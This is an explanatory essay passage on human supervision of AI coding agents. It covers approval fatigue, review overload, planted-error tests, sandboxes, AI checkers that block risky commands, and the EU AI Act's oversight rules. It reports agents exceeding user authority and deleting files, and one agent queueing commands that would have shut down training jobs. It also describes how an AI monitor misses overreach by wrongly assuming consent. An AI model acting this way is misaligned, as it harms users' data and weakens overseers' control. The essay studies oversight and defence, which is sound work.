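| Runs a script | What the script does | Depends on the script | Beforehand, or after a trial run in isolation |
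| Deletes branches from the team's server | Which branches, and who needs them | Only if someone has a copy | Beforehand |
| Posts a file on a public website | Whether it is confidential | No, because others may have copied it | Beforehand |

An approval request often shows the command without explaining its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Some reports involved both problems.

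### How approval becomes routine

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take an action, and explains why the company was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which suggests they read a plan more closely than a single command.

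Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but most of the failure appeared early on, when about five in six testers approved the command. Complacency explains this better than fatigue does. The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result.

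*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

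Even developers who check an agent's code carefully may not check what it does while writing that code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. The figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

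Claude Code users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic interprets these trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

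That may be right, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of watchfulness. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting, so some of the increase may come from users no longer approving each action. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 32% because the user wanted to add missing information or a correction. The data include only the times people stepped in, so, like Fridman's study of Tesla drivers, they don't show how often people should have stepped in but didn't.

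### How software can add time

A car keeps moving while its driver thinks, but an AI agent's command has no effect until it runs, so a developer can lengthen the takeover window by making the agent wait. The developer can also keep earlier versions of files, or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't affect anything important.

Few agent actions need to wait for a person's decision. In a sample of nearly a million actions, Anthropic's own AI model classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions in a day would need a person's decision on about four, few enough for a developer to study properly. The true share could be different, because the model classified one action at a time, without a full record of what customers' systems did afterwards. Even a single irreversible action can also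 do serious damage.

Sandboxes also reduce interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer approval requests in Claude Code when a sandbox determines which actions may go ahead. This works only if someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly. Users can also approve a whole plan at the start, since people give plans closer attention. But the agent may depart from its plan, so something still has to compare its actions with what the user approved.

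A longer window doesn't help with every action. Nobody can make a published password secret again, and an agent that trades at market prices cannot wait an hour for approval, because the price will have moved. A single command can also act both quickly and at large scale. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run, a developer would probably have been too late to stop them. Only a reliable automatic response can handle such commands, as with the fastest failures Bainbridge describes.

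Some harm is reversible only for a while. A developer can easily undo a faulty change on the day it goes in, but after six months other people may have built on it. The time in between is useful only if somebody looks for the fault.

### When there is too much to review

Making an agent wait gives the reviewer more time for each decision but does not increase the total time they have for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The paper measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

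The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

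The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but the pattern suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and gave very little of it to the extra work.

The lighter review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not seem to need more bug fixes over the next two weeks. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warned that their measures miss many defects. Reversals also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and most missed errors may do no visible harm, as in Berman's cockpit observations. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, so results may differ elsewhere.

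Public software projects show a similar shift. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing on the rest.

To stop reviewing some kinds of work, a team would need evidence that this was safe. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends dividing three by the highest error rate the team would accept in unreviewed work, and skipping review only after auditing about that many examples without finding an error. A team willing to accept one bad change in 1,000 would need to audit about 3,000 changes and find no errors. The same rule limited what Fridman's Tesla data could prove.

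When many agents work at once, nobody can read everything they write. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in July 2026. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks.

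### Practice and planted errors

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve actions without close review. The knowledge probably did not make them careless, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. But the result does not support the idea that warning people about risk is enough, and teaching drivers about a car's limits had similarly mixed results.

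Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and propose training closer to that of pilots. Supervisors would regularly do the work themselves without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand. They would also learn to recognise when their attention was fading, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. Employers would avoid asking people to approve an agent's work when those people benefit from its approval. Most of these proposals come from research in other fields, and their effect on people who supervise agents still needs testing.

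Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. This is more practical in software than in aviation, because an employer can show a developer a dangerous command that will never run, as in the experiment with paid testers, whereas an airline can't introduce a fault on a passenger flight to test the crew. A developer who missed the command could take a break or go back for training.

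Such tests could easily become workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers might use the results to judge performance. Developers would then have a reason to reject anything that looked like a trap. Protections like those in airlines' flight data programmes could reduce both problems.

Someone also needs to look for patterns that individual supervisors cannot see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from air traffic control, in which experienced controllers continually test an AI system, compare its errors across different sectors of airspace, and then decide when their colleagues should use it.

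### No flight plan to check against

The cockpit comparison has a weakness. A pilot monitoring has an assigned altitude, an altimeter and a fixed deviation limit to check against. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who check a language model's output often have no single correct answer to compare it with. They can't measure the faults in a mediocre legal argument or a poor software design the way a pilot can see that the aircraft is flying twenty knots too fast.

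Part of the answer is to set limits on what the agent may do separately from judging the quality of its work. A developer may struggle to say whether a design is good, but can decide in advance that the agent must not delete anything on the server, spend more than $50 or send files outside the company. These rules work like an airline's deviation limits. The developers who answered Wu and colleagues seemed to want something similar. In more than half of their answers about what would make them give agents more freedom, they asked for clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo what an agent had done.

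Developers can also create some of the missing instruments. A test that runs the new code and compares the result with the expected one gives a clear pass or fail. But if the agent wrote both the code and the test, the same misunderstanding may affect both, just as two instruments connected to one faulty sensor will show the same wrong reading. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. A test that a person wrote before the agent started would be better evidence.

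In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers of AI-written changes wanted credible evidence that the code worked and a person who would take responsibility for it. They could ask a human author why the code was written that way. An agent can answer too, but its explanation may not reflect what produced the code.

Pilots also need judgement to use their instruments, as the loss of Air France 447 showed. Still, the objection is serious for work that people can't easily test. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because developers can run it to see whether it works, and that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. In those fields, limiting what an agent can do would prevent some kinds of harm, but it wouldn't help people find out that the agent's advice was wrong.

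### Can another AI be the second checker?

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit the project unchecked, but a separate AI model checks riskier commands and can block them. When Anthropic ran this checker on the dangerous commands from its experiment, the checker blocked 89% of them, and the rate did not fall in longer sessions.

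Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

A second checker is most useful if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Anthropic made its checker more independent by withholding the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a bad command was fine, and the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. The checker still receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Similarly, a pilot who reads their own altimeter doesn't have to rely on a colleague's account of the altitude.

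The checker's judgement is probably less independent of the agent than its information is. In a test, it let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The agent may have made the same mistake when it issued the command. Both are language models from the same company and may share a tendency to take a vague request as permission. Anthropic did not report how a checker built on another company's model would have done on these cases.

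The experiment with testers allows a rough comparison between human and AI mistakes. The AI checker allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers rejected only six of those 116 (5%), compared with 13.6% of all 1,053, so some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise as dangerous. If both had checked every command, the share blocked would have been 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89.0% blocked by the AI checker alone.

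That is a poor result for human approval, but these people approved almost everything. Anthropic says that someone who carefully checks every action might be worse off relying on auto mode. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A fixed rule is a more independent check than a second language model, because persuasive wording can't change its result. But a rule only covers what its author thought of. In Yan's experiment, participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having an AI model review it. A team could use fixed rules for the few things an agent must never do and an AI checker for everything else.

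The user remains the last resort, because Claude Code goes back to asking them after the checker has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A developer who has been doing something else for an hour then has to work out what the agent was trying to do and why it kept failing. Like a driver prompted to take over from automation, the developer faces all the problems Bainbridge described, except the shortage of time.

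### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many used in recruitment, education and policing. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside that category.

Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state. The safe state matters because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable.

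The article also says suppliers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The evidence from cockpits and cars suggests that awareness alone will do little. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from an association of privacy professionals, adds that overseers need both training and enough authority to question the system. Authority matters in cockpits too, where some first officers hesitate to correct a captain.

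The Act requires a second person for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can pick a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are sensible because a second person who knows the first one's answer may simply agree. However, EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

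Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks and the system's degree of autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that such approvals should not be compulsory because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment and the survey by Wu and colleagues both support the argument. A better rule would require suppliers or employers to measure how many planted errors their overseers catch, which Article 14 does not require.

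These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
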